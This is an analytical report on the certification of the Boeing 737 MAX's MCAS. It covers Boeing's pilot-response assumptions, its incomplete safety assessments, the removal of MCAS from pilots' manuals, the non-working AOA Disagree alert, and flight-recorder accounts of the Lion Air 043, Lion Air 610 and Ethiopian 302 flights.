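Boeing used these assumptions for the flight controls of all its models, not just for MCAS, and they were consistent with FAA rules and guidance. They also depend on one another. FAA rules allow a pull of up to 75 pounds with both hands for a short time, but only 10 pounds for a long time. A pilot can therefore hold the nose up with the column for a while, but has to re-trim promptly, as the third assumption expects, to avoid a prolonged pull.

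The assumptions came with a time. FAA guidance commonly allows one second for a pilot to recognise a malfunction and three more to react. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, Boeing applied this to MCAS as follows:

0.27 degrees per second × 4 seconds = 1.08 degrees

Boeing assumed that a pilot could easily overcome a little over one degree of stabilizer movement. But a full activation at low speed was 2.5 degrees, and MCAS completed only about 43 per cent of that in the first four seconds. At 0.27 degrees per second, the full movement took a little over nine seconds, which agrees with the nine- and ten-second activations that the flight recorders captured on the accident flights.

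Response time had mattered much less for the original MCAS. At 0.27 degrees per second, it would reach its 0.6-degree limit in just over two seconds, before Boeing expected the pilot to respond, so a slower pilot would face the same 0.6 degrees. After March 2016, every second of delay between the fourth and the ninth left the aircraft further out of trim.

The calculation also holds only if the pilot uses the trim switches or the cutout switches to stop the stabilizer at 1.08 degrees. Pulling back on the column does not stop it, even if the pilot does so within two seconds, which is faster than Boeing assumed. The crews on the accident flights did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

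The four-second assumption had a weak basis. The guidance tells test pilots to wait three seconds after recognising a fault before starting to recover, so that the test is not too easy. Manufacturers seem to have treated this delay as a prediction of how fast an airline pilot would respond. The review team traced the three seconds to guidance from 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly, and found no study that supported the figure. FAA experiments with private pilots had recorded delays of many seconds and sometimes minutes. A NASA study of working airline pilots also found much longer times than the guidance assumes, even for events the pilots expected. Manufacturers had to justify the recognition time they assumed only if it was less than one second.

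In another test, Boeing moved the stabilizer more slowly than MCAS would. Certification rules require an aircraft to remain controllable after its trim has run for three seconds at the normal rate. Boeing demonstrated this at 0.2 degrees per second, the rate of the pilots' electric trim with the flaps up, which moved the stabilizer 0.6 degrees. At the MCAS rate, it would have moved 0.81 degrees.

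Boeing engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations and concluded that several would be no worse than one, since the pilot would trim the aircraft fully after each. This follows if the third assumption always holds. If a pilot corrects only part of the movement, the error builds up with each activation, and Boeing did not test that case.

### What the simulator tests included

Boeing tested its grading in late 2012, in an engineering simulator with a moving cockpit. Test pilots faced a runaway stabilizer in a wind-up turn and another in level flight. In both cases, engineers simulated a nose-down stabilizer movement at the same rate and for the same length of time as MCAS would command. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavier and noticed the nose going down. They could recover with the elevators alone, and had electric trim to relieve the load. They also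 had the cutout switches but did not need them. Boeing graded the failure as major.

The engineers did not simulate a false angle-of-attack reading, so the test pilots did not face the stick shaker, conflicting airspeeds and altitudes, or warnings that such a reading causes. The NTSB found that the safety report on the stabilizer trim did not mention these effects either.

Boeing explained that it had wanted to study how pilots respond to an unintended activation, whatever the cause. This approach has some merit, because many faults could make a stabilizer run away, and a test that covers them all is more useful than a test of one. But it works only if the fault has no other effects in the cockpit. The fault most likely to trigger MCAS also set off other alarms, which obscured the problem and suggested that the airspeed was wrong or the plane was about to stall.

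The simulator tests also used test pilots who were waiting for a particular malfunction and knew how to correct it, unlike airline pilots on a routine flight. The Joint Authorities Technical Review made this point about the response times, but it applies equally to the whole exercise.

A simulator result from 2012 should have drawn attention to how much the grade depended on the pilot's reaction time. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation and had judged the outcome catastrophic. According to Boeing's records, this was because the pilot could not stop the aircraft from going too fast. Boeing called the test a "slow reaction time scenario", but it is unclear whether the pilot reacted slowly or delayed on purpose.

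The same failure became catastrophic rather than major when the pilot took ten seconds to respond instead of four. In this scenario, the stabilizer would keep moving until the pilot reacted. At the MCAS rate, it would move 2.7 degrees in ten seconds, slightly more than the 2.5 degrees that Boeing would allow for a single activation four years later. The comparison is not exact, because a degree of stabilizer movement has more effect at high speed than at low speed. Still, Boeing had evidence from its own simulator that a movement of about this size could be fatal in some conditions, and the FAA did not receive that evidence.

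It is uncertain whether Boeing tested the larger movement in the simulator in 2016. Its requirements document recorded that after the March change, flight crews reassessed the hazards in the simulator and engineers did further analysis, but the grade did not change. KNKT's report is inconsistent about what Boeing tested. KNKT relays Boeing's account that pilots tried the full low-speed activation and rated it minor, but elsewhere concludes that Boeing simulated only the 0.6-degree limit and never the 2.5-degree one. Even on Boeing's account, the tests did not include a false sensor reading, the alarms that go with it or repeated activations.

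According to the House committee, Boeing engineers and an authorised representative raised concerns in 2015 about MCAS relying on a single sensor, and in 2016 about false readings and whether a pilot could counter repeated activations. The committee found that colleagues did not investigate the concerns thoroughly and in some cases dismissed them.

### A safety assessment of an earlier version

Boeing kept the requirements for the MCAS software in a document that it revised as the design changed. The Joint Authorities Technical Review compared the revisions with the safety work:

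| Revision | What the team found |
|---|---|
| C | Included only high-speed values, as on the 767 tanker; the last version covered by the system safety assessment |
| D | Added low-speed values during flight tests |
| E | The version on the aircraft that the FAA certified |

The team found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the MCAS software after Revision C. The formal assessment therefore described MCAS as working in fast manoeuvres, although on the certified aircraft it also worked at low speed and could move the stabilizer much farther. Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019) quotes KNKT's conclusion that the new limit allowed "a much greater movement of the stabilizer" than the original assessment had specified.

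Boeing left the assessment unchanged because it considered high speed the critical case. A given movement of the stabilizer has the greatest effect at high speed, and the limit there had barely changed, from 0.6 to 0.65 degrees, so Boeing reasoned that the hazard classification should stay the same. This is a fair argument for a single activation and a pilot who responds on time. It fails when a false sensor reading persists, because each new activation at low speed could add up to 2.5 degrees. It also doesn't account for how much more often airliners fly in those low-speed conditions.

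Boeing used similar reasoning when it decided not to revise a separate study of single and multiple sensor failures after adding MCAS to the design. The study had examined what would happen if one angle-of-attack sensor stopped working and the other gave false readings. Boeing had already classed that combination as potentially catastrophic but acceptable, because two independent failures on one flight are so unlikely. Engineers saw no need to revise the study because MCAS could not make its worst case any worse. But with MCAS, false readings from one sensor were enough to move the stabilizer, even if the other sensor worked perfectly. The study did not examine this far more dangerous effect of a single failure, which was much more likely than two failures together.

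Boeing spread its analysis of MCAS over several documents, and no one brought the pieces together. It also reused parts of the NG's safety assessment without checking closely enough that they still applied. Hazard assessments are meant to help shape a design, but the review team had the impression that Boeing's recorded one that engineers had already settled. Boeing relied on the pilot first with MCAS, although its own instructions told designers to remove a hazard if they could, then to add protective features or warnings, and to rely on the pilot only after that.

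## How MCAS was approved and left out of pilots' manuals, 2013–2017

Boeing's safety assessment relied on pilots to stop a false MCAS activation within seconds, so their knowledge of the system mattered. Boeing's engineers supplied information to the company's unit members and to the FAA's engineers. A separate FAA group decided what training pilots needed, and airlines passed Boeing's manuals and courses on to their crews. By the time the FAA approved the aircraft, people in most of these groups had heard of MCAS, but far fewer knew that Boeing had extended it to slow flight in March 2016.

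### What to call MCAS

Boeing once planned a cockpit warning light bearing MCAS's name, which would come on if the system failed to operate. The light appears in a November 2012 design memo published by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Boeing dropped the light, and a senior engineer later explained that the existing light for Speed Trim System failures also covered MCAS. An MCAS light would have shown every MAX pilot that the aircraft had a system of that name, but it would not have helped on the accident flights, where MCAS operated when it should not have.

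In May 2013 a group of Boeing employees considered dropping the name MCAS altogether. The concern recorded in the company's tracking database was cost, since every "new buzzword" meant changes to manuals and training for Boeing and the airlines. According to a 7 June email summarising the discussion, "there may be greater certification and training impact" as well if Boeing emphasised that MCAS was a new function.

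The group decided to keep using the name MCAS inside the company and to describe the system to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim. It also agreed that a presentation to the European regulator, EASA, would match that description. A unit member who worked on automatic flight systems was asked to check the plan and agreed to it.

Boeing correctly told the committee in 2020 that the team had recommended keeping the name and that its manager had agreed, but the manager and the unit member also seem to have accepted the rest of the plan. In Boeing's favor, no senior manager attended the meeting, and the description was technically accurate. Employees also didn't keep to it strictly, and the committee acknowledges that Boeing gave the FAA some material that called MCAS new. The 2013 records are therefore weak evidence that Boeing hid MCAS from regulators, but strong evidence that some employees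 chose their words to avoid scrutiny and extra training.

According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, other engineers didn't call MCAS new because Boeing had already built a similar system for its 767 tanker. The tanker's version was much more limited, though. It took readings from at least two angle-of-attack sensors and moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and a pilot could stop it by pulling back on the column. The review team thought these differences were large enough that Boeing should have told the FAA that MCAS was new.

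### What unit members knew

Unit members were well placed to warn the FAA about a problem. Some asked good questions about MCAS but got poor answers. In June 2016 an adviser to the unit members asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack or Mach reading was faulty, and a colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. On both accident flights, MCAS instead kept operating on false readings.

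A week after that exchange, Boeing met to review MCAS. According to the minutes, participants discussed a sensor that falsely read high and concluded that other systems, such as the stick shaker, would react to it too. They judged the effect of MCAS "small in comparison" and saw no need for a redesign. They correctly predicted that several things would go wrong in the cockpit at once, but they treated the other alarms as a reason to worry less about MCAS and did not consider that those alarms might keep a crew from noticing the trim. Boeing later told the FAA that the reasoning behind its view of repeated activations was in an email about this meeting and not in the formal certification records.

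Unit members also had access to the 2012 simulator result that a test pilot had judged catastrophic. Boeing repeated that result in six versions of its internal requirements document between 2015 and 2018. At least four unit members prepared, reviewed, approved or received these versions. The committee found no sign that any of the four told the FAA, and Boeing could find no record of sharing the documents. No rule specifically required Boeing to share them.

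Information did not reliably reach senior staff within Boeing either. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer for the MAX, approved the March 2016 redesign. He confirmed in a 2020 interview that he had not known at the time that MCAS used a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a slow response could be catastrophic. The FAA therefore could not safely take his approval as a sign that Boeing's leadership had weighed those risks.

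### What reached the FAA's engineers

Boeing told the FAA about MCAS early in the project. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the first briefings gave limited information and described MCAS as a change to Speed Trim that would activate only in certain conditions. FAA engineers therefore did not single it out for detailed review.

Details about MCAS were hard to find in the certification documents. Because the MAX was a derivative, Boeing wrote many of these documents as revisions of those for the 737 NG, and the description of MCAS was scattered across several of them. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the documents Boeing submitted would not have made FAA staff aware of which signals MCAS used or how far it could move the stabilizer. The agency was "not completely unaware" of MCAS, but different groups within it had received different information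 about the system.

The FAA received only a summary of the hazard assessment, while the details and some important assumptions stayed in Boeing's internal documents. The summary arrived when the aircraft was about to begin its official certification flight tests, too late for the FAA to influence the design.

The FAA and a manufacturer can settle an unusual design question in an issue paper, which sets out each side's position and how the design will comply with regulations. They produced 88 issue papers for the MAX, including four on flight controls, but none specifically about MCAS. The review team believed that FAA engineers who understood MCAS would probably have asked for one because MCAS used the stabilizer in an unusual way. The team thought the paper would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevators. At the least, an issue paper would have given a full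 description of MCAS to people qualified to question it.

Certification rules also require a manufacturer to show that trained pilots can work safely with the equipment they use in the cockpit. Boeing thought of MCAS as something that worked in the background, without the crew's involvement, so it did not identify MCAS as subject to this rule, and no one designed tests of how pilots would interact with it.

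### Handing over the MCAS safety documents

The FAA let Boeing's ODA accept many of the certification plans at the outset, but it kept the main safety documents covering MCAS for itself. It gave them up late in the project, as the NTSB's account of the dates shows:

| Document | The FAA's first decision | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Safety analysis of the stabilizer system | Kept approval for itself in April 2015 | Boeing submitted revision F in November 2016; in December the FAA accepted it and delegated approval to the ODA |
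| Safety analysis of the automatic flight system, including the flight control computers | Kept approval for itself | In January 2017 the FAA rejected revision K because it needed corrections, and delegated approval of the corrected version |

The FAA approved the aircraft in March 2017. It had kept control of both documents until late in the project and may have felt that only minor work remained. But it gave up the final decision on the second document while sending it back for corrections, so a Boeing employee judged whether Boeing had made them properly.

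Even if the FAA had reviewed the documents itself instead of delegating them to Boeing, it might have missed the problem, because Boeing had not updated its safety assessment for the low-speed version of MCAS. A careful FAA engineer could have approved an analysis that was accurate only for the earlier version. The Joint Authorities Technical Review nevertheless believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. That seems plausible if the FAA had questioned Boeing's engineers about the system, but less so if it had only signed the final document.

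### Who knew about the low-speed version

Boeing planned to tell the FAA about the March 2016 redesign. The presentation that managers approved included a plan for FAA pilots to try the new software in a simulator in June and in flight in July. Boeing later said it had repeatedly told the FAA and foreign regulators about the wider operating range, and that FAA staff had seen the new software working during certification flights.

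The inspector general's findings partly support this account. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020), FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the staff responsible for approving pilot training told investigators they did not. The inspector general also found that Boeing had not submitted documents to the FAA detailing the change. Teal told House investigators that the certification plans would have had to be updated, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not updated them.

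Both accounts can be true, because Boeing disclosed the new version of MCAS to people who flew the aircraft but left it out of the documents on which other FAA staff relied. A test flight is a poor way to inform an agency, since only those who take part and those they talk to afterwards learn about the change. The result was "an incomplete understanding of the scope and potential safety impacts" of the changes (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2020). The FAA shares the blame, because nobody there made sure that what its test pilots learned reached its engineers and training specialists.

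### The price of a simulator session

Pilots moving to a new version of an aircraft need training on how it differs from the old one. The FAA grades this training from Level A, for which reading a bulletin can be enough, to Level E, which takes place in a full flight simulator or the aircraft itself. Level B covers differences that affect procedures only slightly, and pilots can complete it with a lecture or computer lesson followed by a test.

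Boeing designed the MAX so that 737 NG pilots would need no more than Level B differences training. In May 2013, Teal sent senior colleagues a list of risks to the programme. One was that differences training might exceed 16 hours at Level B, which could result from the rule on crew alerts, from which Boeing was seeking an exception, or from an autopilot change that adding MCAS had made necessary. Boeing's engineering leaders therefore connected MCAS with training costs from early on.

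Boeing had a commercial reason to avoid simulator training for MAX pilots. An airline that sends a pilot to a simulator pays for the session and loses a day or more of that pilot's work, and few airlines had a MAX simulator. According to The Columbian's *Inspector general report details how Boeing played down MCAS*, Southwest Airlines, a key early customer with a large 737 fleet, demanded that its pilots not need simulator training. Under its 2011 contract with Southwest, Boeing would take $1 million off the price of each MAX if the FAA required such training. A decision by a few FAA officials could therefore cost Boeing a great deal of money with this one customer.

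The Los Angeles Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Boeing had talked Lion Air out of simulator training the airline wanted for its pilots. If so, Boeing not only avoided a training requirement but also discouraged a customer from exceeding the minimum. The training may not have prepared Lion Air's crews for MCAS, however, because instructors would have planned the sessions from manuals that did not describe it and would have had no particular reason to practise a false activation.

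The FAA questioned the Level B target in an issue paper on training, which raised the concern that the many differences between the NG and the MAX might together require more than Level B, even if no single difference did. Boeing replied that the FAA had not considered cumulative effects in earlier, similar projects and that the agency's guidance did not require it to. The FAA accepted this answer on 26 January 2016. As with the Changed Product Rule, Boeing had to justify the changes one at a time, and no one had to assess their combined effect on pilots.

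### How MCAS came out of the manual

An airliner's Airplane Flight Manual needs FAA approval, and regulations require it to contain all normal, non-normal and emergency procedures. The Flight Crew Operating Manual (FCOM), which pilots use most, describes the aircraft's systems and how to operate them. FAA guidance allowed Boeing to keep the approved manual short and put most of the procedures in the FCOM, which the FAA does not approve. Boeing could then change those procedures without going back to the agency's certification staff. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought the guidance contradicted the regulations.

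Early drafts of the MAX's flight crew operations manual (FCOM) described MCAS. Boeing's senior managers approved the low-speed redesign on 30 March 2016, in a meeting that began at about 8 a.m. At 11:16 that morning, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 emailed an official in the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group, which advises on training and operations. The pilot asked to remove MCAS from the FCOM and training material, saying that it operated "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope", and the official agreed.

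That description fitted the original MCAS better than the version that managers had approved that morning. The FAA official did not know that Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful. The committee could not establish whether the technical pilot knew. If he did not, two parts of Boeing were making decisions about MCAS that morning without talking to each other. When he found out became a central question in a later criminal case, in which a jury acquitted him.

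The argument for removing even the new version of MCAS from the manual is fair, but only for normal operation. With working sensors, MCAS would operate only at angles of attack that airline pilots almost never reach, so most of them would never see it. However, pilots would need the manual most when something had gone wrong.

Because the FCOM did not need approval, one informal exchange was enough to settle the removal of MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no formal process for getting specialists in certification, operations, maintenance and human factors to agree to the removal. Such a process would have brought the request to someone who knew about the redesign, or at least given several people the chance to ask. In 2021 the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General recommended that the Aircraft Evaluation Group formally document its approvals. The office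 still lists the recommendation as open.

### How the training board reached its decision

The FAA set up a Flight Standardization Board, drawing on the Aircraft Evaluation Group, to evaluate the training Boeing proposed for MAX pilots. The board worked from Boeing's list of differences between the NG and MAX cockpits. In January 2017, Boeing's chief technical pilot also asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the tables of differences. By then Boeing had been working with the low-speed version of MCAS for more than nine months.

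The board chose Level B training that did not cover MCAS. It could not have judged how hard a false activation would be to handle, since it did not know what the system could now do. The Joint Authorities Technical Review pointed out that the board also had no way of telling that its information was incomplete. Its members might have chosen Level B even with a full description, because Boeing classed an unwanted activation as an ordinary runaway stabilizer, for which all 737 pilots already train. But they would have had a reason to ask how the failure would appear to pilots.

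The board's practical checks were unlikely to fill the gap, because its evaluation flights did not measure how crews performed and used pilots with more experience than many airline pilots have. A validation flight had an experienced airline captain in the left seat and a test pilot in the right. The United States requires 1,500 hours of flying before a pilot can join a large airline, but some other countries let co-pilots fly with far fewer. The FAA was in effect setting a standard for crews in many countries after observing some of the best-qualified pilots in the United States.

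### An alert that did not work

Pilots also lacked a warning that the approved design included. The message "AOA DISAGREE" should appear on both pilots' displays when the two angle-of-attack sensors differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. It had been standard on the 737 NG, and Boeing intended it to be standard on the MAX.

The MAX's display software mistakenly tied the AOA DISAGREE message to the optional angle-of-attack indicator, so the message never appeared on aircraft without the indicator, which made up most of the fleet. Boeing's engineers discovered the error in 2017, after deliveries had begun. Boeing concluded that the missing message did not make the aircraft unsafe and decided to correct the error in a software update planned for 2020. It did not tell airlines or the FAA until after the Lion Air crash.

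FAA rules did not require the AOA Disagree message, but once it was part of the approved design, it had to work on every MAX Boeing built. It did not work on most new MAX aircraft, so their airworthiness certificates were wrong on this point. Boeing knew this for over a year and kept delivering the aircraft.

The alert described in the FCOM did not work on most 737 MAX aircraft, and it is uncertain how much it would have helped. The sensors on Lion Air 610 disagreed by twice the threshold, so a working alert should have appeared. It would have told the crew that a sensor was probably at fault, but they could have connected a faulty sensor with the moving trim wheel only if they had known about MCAS, which was on every aircraft but was left out of the FCOM. The alert would probably have been more useful to the mechanics who examined the aircraft after its previous flight, because it would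 have pointed them to the part that needed replacing.

### Were airlines and pilots "never told"?

Boeing wrote to the committee in September 2020 that its employees had repeatedly disclosed MCAS by name to the FAA, foreign regulators and customers, and had called it new. The committee, which was otherwise very critical of Boeing, agreed that the company had not hidden MCAS from regulators "or even some airlines". Both statements contradict the frequent criticism that Boeing never told anyone outside the company about MCAS.

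The FCOM's list of abbreviations still spelled out MCAS. When Brazil's aviation regulator evaluated the MAX, it included MCAS among the differences that pilots had to learn about, which shows that a regulator could find out about the system and decide that pilots should know of it. Maintenance documents are harder to count as disclosure, because Boeing planned in 2013 to avoid expanding the maintenance manual, and pilots do not train from that manual anyway.

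Regulators and at least some airlines were therefore told about MCAS, but it is close to the truth to say that most pilots never were. Pilots could not learn from an entry in a list of abbreviations when the system operated, what it moved or how to stop it, and the official Indonesian inquiry found no such information in the material that Lion Air's crew had. Briefings to an airline's engineers or managers helped pilots only if someone passed the information on, and the FAA had little reason to require that after it had agreed to take MCAS out of the manual and the differences tables.

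### Boeing's reason for leaving it out

Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, explained MCAS's omission from the manuals to Congress in October 2019. He said training material should give pilots what they need to fly the aircraft "rather than try to educate them on the system details". The principle is reasonable, because an airliner has far more software than any pilot could study, and details that a crew will never use make the important ones harder to find. Boeing also believed that pilots did not need to know why the stabilizer was moving, because the runaway stabilizer procedure was the same whatever the cause.

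Records from 2013 suggest another motive for leaving MCAS out of the manuals, because employees then discussed the cost of manuals and training, not the risk of overloading pilots. Boeing could have had both reasons, but the principle of not overloading pilots would be more convincing if the company had applied it before it knew what the alternative would cost.

A second objection, which holds even if Boeing's motives were good, is that the procedure helps only if pilots recognise that they need it. KNKT reasoned that a crew who did not know about MCAS might mistake its stabilizer movements for those of the slower Speed Trim System. A pilot who knew that a second system existed and moved the stabilizer faster would have had a better chance of telling a fault from normal operation.

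After simulator tests in November 2012, a Boeing engineer asked two test pilots whether "pilot training/knowledge" of MCAS would make crews respond quickly enough to justify grading a runaway in a steep turn as hazardous. The alternative was to assume that some pilots would not recognise it in time and grade it as catastrophic. Boeing kept the lower grade. Its requirements document continued to cite pilot training in recognising a runaway as part of the justification, even after the company had removed MCAS from the material that pilots would study.

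Boeing changed its position after the accidents. At the October 2019 hearing, John Hamilton, the chief engineer of its commercial aircraft division, said the company now understood that pilots wanted more information and would add it to the operating and training manuals.

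## The two accidents and what pilots were told between them, 2018–2019

Three airline crews faced false MCAS activations. The first crew's manuals did not describe the system, but they landed safely in Jakarta on 28 October 2018. The same aircraft crashed the next morning with a different crew. The third crew, at Ethiopian Airlines, flew four months after Boeing and the FAA had issued instructions for this failure. They used the cutout switches 38 seconds after the first activation, but the aircraft still crashed.

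The flight recorders, as the NTSB and the two national inquiries read them, give this comparison:

| | Lion Air 043 | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian Airlines 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 28 October 2018 | 29 October 2018 | 10 March 2019 |
| Left sensor read higher than right by | about 20° | about 20° | about 59° |
| Time in the air | about 96 minutes | 11 minutes | 6 minutes |
| MCAS activations | several | 27 | 4, one with the motor switched off |
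| Cutout switches | used, and left off after one trial | not used | used, then switched back on |

### The flight that landed

Lion Air 043 left Denpasar for Jakarta almost three hours late, with the replacement sensor newly fitted. According to KNKT, the stick shaker started as the aircraft left the ground and ran until landing. At about 400 feet the captain, who was flying, saw a warning that the two airspeed displays disagreed. He held the nose at 15 degrees and left the thrust unchanged. Then he compared the two pilots' displays, decided his own was wrong and gave the controls to the first officer. After handing over, he checked both displays against the standby instrument, which confirmed his judgement.

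An off-duty first officer from the Lion Air group, who was qualified on the MAX, was in the cockpit's spare seat. When the captain looked down to get the handbook of emergency checklists, this third pilot warned him that the aircraft was diving. Press reports in March 2019 credited the third pilot with working out what was wrong, but according to KNKT, the third pilot noticed the dive and the captain made the diagnosis. The warning still helped, because the captain was looking away and the other pilot was struggling with the control column.

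The first officer said the column was heavy, and the captain advised re-trimming. The captain then noticed that the stabilizer moved nose-down again by itself a few seconds after each correction. After three of these movements the first officer could hardly hold the column, and the captain moved the switches to CUTOUT. When he switched the power back on a few minutes later, the nose-down trim returned almost at once, so he cut the power again, and the crew trimmed with the hand wheel for the rest of the flight.

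This crew did roughly what Boeing had expected of pilots, but they took much longer than the four seconds in its safety assessment and didn't understand what was causing the problem. The captain learned which switches worked by trying them, and the plane was high enough for him to try them twice.

He then flew on to Jakarta. He had worked through three checklists, none of which included an instruction to land at the nearest suitable airport. Most crews have been more cautious. Boeing's records list 30 flights with stick shaker activations on its aircraft between 2001 and 2018. Crews turned back or diverted on 24 of them and continued on five, including this one.

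### What the next crew did not learn

After landing, the captain told an engineer about three problems and entered them in the maintenance log: the airspeeds disagreed, the altitudes disagreed, and a warning light had come on for the system that gives the control column its feel. He left out the stick shaker, which he thought the other faults had caused, and his use of the cutout switches, which he had returned to their normal position. The AOA DISAGREE message was missing, so he could not report it, and KNKT concluded that only the repair task for that message would have fixed the fault.

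The captain reported electronically to the airline's safety department that the Speed Trim System was "running to the wrong direction". The department acknowledged the report at about 08:30 the next morning, two hours after Flight 610 had crashed.

KNKT found no sign on the voice recorder that the pilots of flight 610 discussed even the problems that were in the log. A fuller entry might have mattered more to the engineers than to the pilots. Anyone who read that the stick shaker had run for a whole flight and that the crew had disabled the electric trim would have had good reason to ground the aircraft. If it had flown anyway, its pilots would at least have known which switches had helped.

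### Lion Air 610

The airline called the first officer at four in the morning and changed his schedule to put him on flight 610. The captain had the flu and coughed about 15 times in an hour on the cockpit recording. Both pilots had more than 4,000 hours on the 737.

The stick shaker started during take-off, as it had the day before. Less than a minute after lift-off, the captain asked for the unreliable-airspeed memory items, which pilots must know by heart. The first officer did not respond. When the captain later asked for the checklist, the first officer could not find it at first, and he did not start reading it aloud until more than three and a half minutes after the first request. The checklist dealt with airspeed and did not mention the stabilizer.

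MCAS first activated when the flaps came fully up, about two minutes into the flight, and ran for ten seconds. The captain called for the flaps to be extended again, which stopped MCAS for more than two and a half minutes because it worked only with the flaps up. The crew did not know that this had stopped MCAS, and they raised the flaps again. The recorder picked up no discussion of why.

MCAS then activated 26 times in six and a half minutes. The captain countered the first 21 activations by trimming nose-up, usually for three to seven seconds, and mostly kept the stabilizer close to where it should have been. He was also answering the first officer, while controllers who knew only of a "flight control problem" kept giving the crew new headings. He asked for an engineer travelling on board to come to the cockpit, though the engineer was not qualified on the MAX.

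Then the captain asked the first officer to take over. KNKT's extracts from the voice recorder contain no explanation of the trimming he had been doing. The stabilizer was at 5.4 units, and the first officer's corrections were much shorter than the captain's:

| MCAS activation | Stabilizer afterwards | First officer's nose-up trim | Recorded pull on his column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | 3.4 units | 1 second | – |
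| 3 seconds | 2.9 units | 1 second, then 4 seconds | 65 lb |
| 8 seconds | 1.3 units | 2 seconds | 82 lb |
| 4 seconds | 0.3 units | 2 seconds | 93 lb |

The fifth MCAS activation began a second before the recording stopped. The captain was talking to the controller for most of the last minute of the recording. When the first officer exclaimed that the aircraft was flying down, the captain answered that it was OK.

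The handover shows how much the outcome depended on the captain's habit with the trim switches. He had kept the aircraft flyable for more than five minutes without finding the cause, and the first officer lost control less than a minute after taking over. Neither identified a runaway stabilizer. The movement stopped whenever they trimmed and started again five seconds later, so it did not look like a motor stuck running.

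### Boeing's bulletin, the FAA's directive and the name MCAS

Boeing published a bulletin for MAX pilots on 6 November 2018, eight days after the Lion Air crash. It explained that a false angle-of-attack reading could make the stabilizer trim nose-down for up to ten seconds at a time, and that the movement could resume five seconds after the pilot stopped trimming. The bulletin told pilots to follow the existing runaway stabilizer procedure. A note added that they could use electric trim to reduce the force on the control column before moving the stabilizer trim switches to CUTOUT.

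The next day the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive, an order requiring airlines to add similar text to the approved flight manual. The directive warned of "possible impact with terrain". According to the NTSB, it also listed the signs a pilot might notice and stressed that the switches must stay at CUTOUT for the rest of the flight.

Neither document named MCAS. Pilots could learn from them how to recognize the failure and which switches to use, but not that new software was moving the stabilizer. Boeing named and described the system in a message to MAX operators on 10 November, twelve days after the crash.

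Pilots were angry that they had not been told about MCAS. The Allied Pilots Association, the union at American Airlines, told its members that this was the first description of the system they had seen. On 27 November its representatives met Boeing managers and complained that pilots deserved to know what was on their aircraft. Mike Sinnett, a Boeing vice-president, replied that he did not know whether understanding the system would have changed the outcome. That answer is hard to accept for Lion Air 610, because a pilot who knew that MCAS activated only with the flaps up would have had a reason to keep them extended.

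### The FAA's estimate of future crashes

In an analysis dated 3 December 2018, FAA staff estimated that without a change to MCAS, the MAX fleet would suffer 15.4 more fatal accidents over its lifetime. They assumed that the fleet would have about 4,800 aircraft and that 99 in 100 crews would handle a false activation correctly.

This estimate was some 50 times higher than certification allows, assuming each aircraft flies 60,000 hours in its life. The fleet would then fly 288 million hours, and the target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours would permit about 0.3 accidents.

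Even so, the estimate may have been too low. The number of accidents should rise in proportion to the share of crews who fail, so if ten crews in 100 failed instead of the assumed one, the same method would give about 154. In December 2018 the FAA knew of two crews that had met the fault. One had crashed, and the other had dealt with it only after at least three activations and a warning from a third pilot. Two cases are too few to establish a rate, and neither crew had seen the directive, but they don't support the assumption that 99 crews in 100 would handle the fault.

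The FAA let the MAX keep flying, treating the directive as a temporary measure to limit the risk while Boeing rewrote the software. Airlines and pilots had instructions for the emergency, but the FAA did not publish its estimate of how often it might kill people. The estimate became public at a congressional hearing a year later.

### Ethiopian Airlines 302

The aircraft that crashed in Ethiopia was less than four months old. Its maintenance records show that the airline had revised the flight manual as the FAA's directive required, according to the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022). The captain was 29 and had 8,122 flying hours, 103 of them on the MAX. The first officer was 25 and had 361 hours in total.

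Both angle-of-attack sensors worked normally during the take-off run. Seconds after lift-off, the left one jumped to 74.5 degrees while the right read about 15. The captain's stick shaker started, his airspeed and altitude readings fell below the true values, and a master caution light came on for the anti-ice system.

The captain tried three times to engage the autopilot, and on the third attempt it stayed on for 32 seconds. The false reading had also corrupted the calculated minimum speed, so the autopilot lowered the nose to gain speed that the aircraft did not need. While the autopilot was on, the captain called for the flaps to come up. MCAS could operate only with the autopilot off and the flaps up. The autopilot disconnected itself at 05:39:56 UTC, and the flaps were fully up four seconds later.

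The stabilizer was at 4.6 units when MCAS first activated:

| Time (UTC) | Event | Stabilizer afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 05:40:00 | First activation, 9 seconds | 2.1 units |
| 05:40:14 | Captain trims nose-up for 2 seconds | 2.3 units |
| 05:40:22 | Second activation, 7 seconds | about 0.4 units (calculated) |
| 05:40:28 | Captain trims nose-up for 9 seconds | 2.3 units |
| 05:40:38 | Crew moves the switches to CUTOUT | 2.3 units |
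| 05:40:43 | Third activation, motor without power | 2.3 units |
| 05:43:11 | Power back on, two very short nose-up inputs | 2.3 units |
| 05:43:21 | Fourth activation, 5 seconds | 1.0 unit |

The first officer, the least experienced of the four pilots on the two accident flights, was the only one to suggest using the cutout switches. He suggested it twice, and the captain agreed. The third MCAS activation then had no effect, as the bulletin had stated.

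But the captain had cancelled only the second activation. Most of the first remained, and the cutout switches froze the stabilizer about 2.3 units below where it had been before MCAS started. A note in Boeing's bulletin told pilots they could relieve the column forces before using the cutout switches, but did not require it. Removing the remaining 2.3 units would have taken another 11 or 12 seconds on the trim switch, at the pilots' trim rate of 0.2 degrees per second and roughly one degree per unit. MCAS could not have interrupted while the captain held the trim switch.

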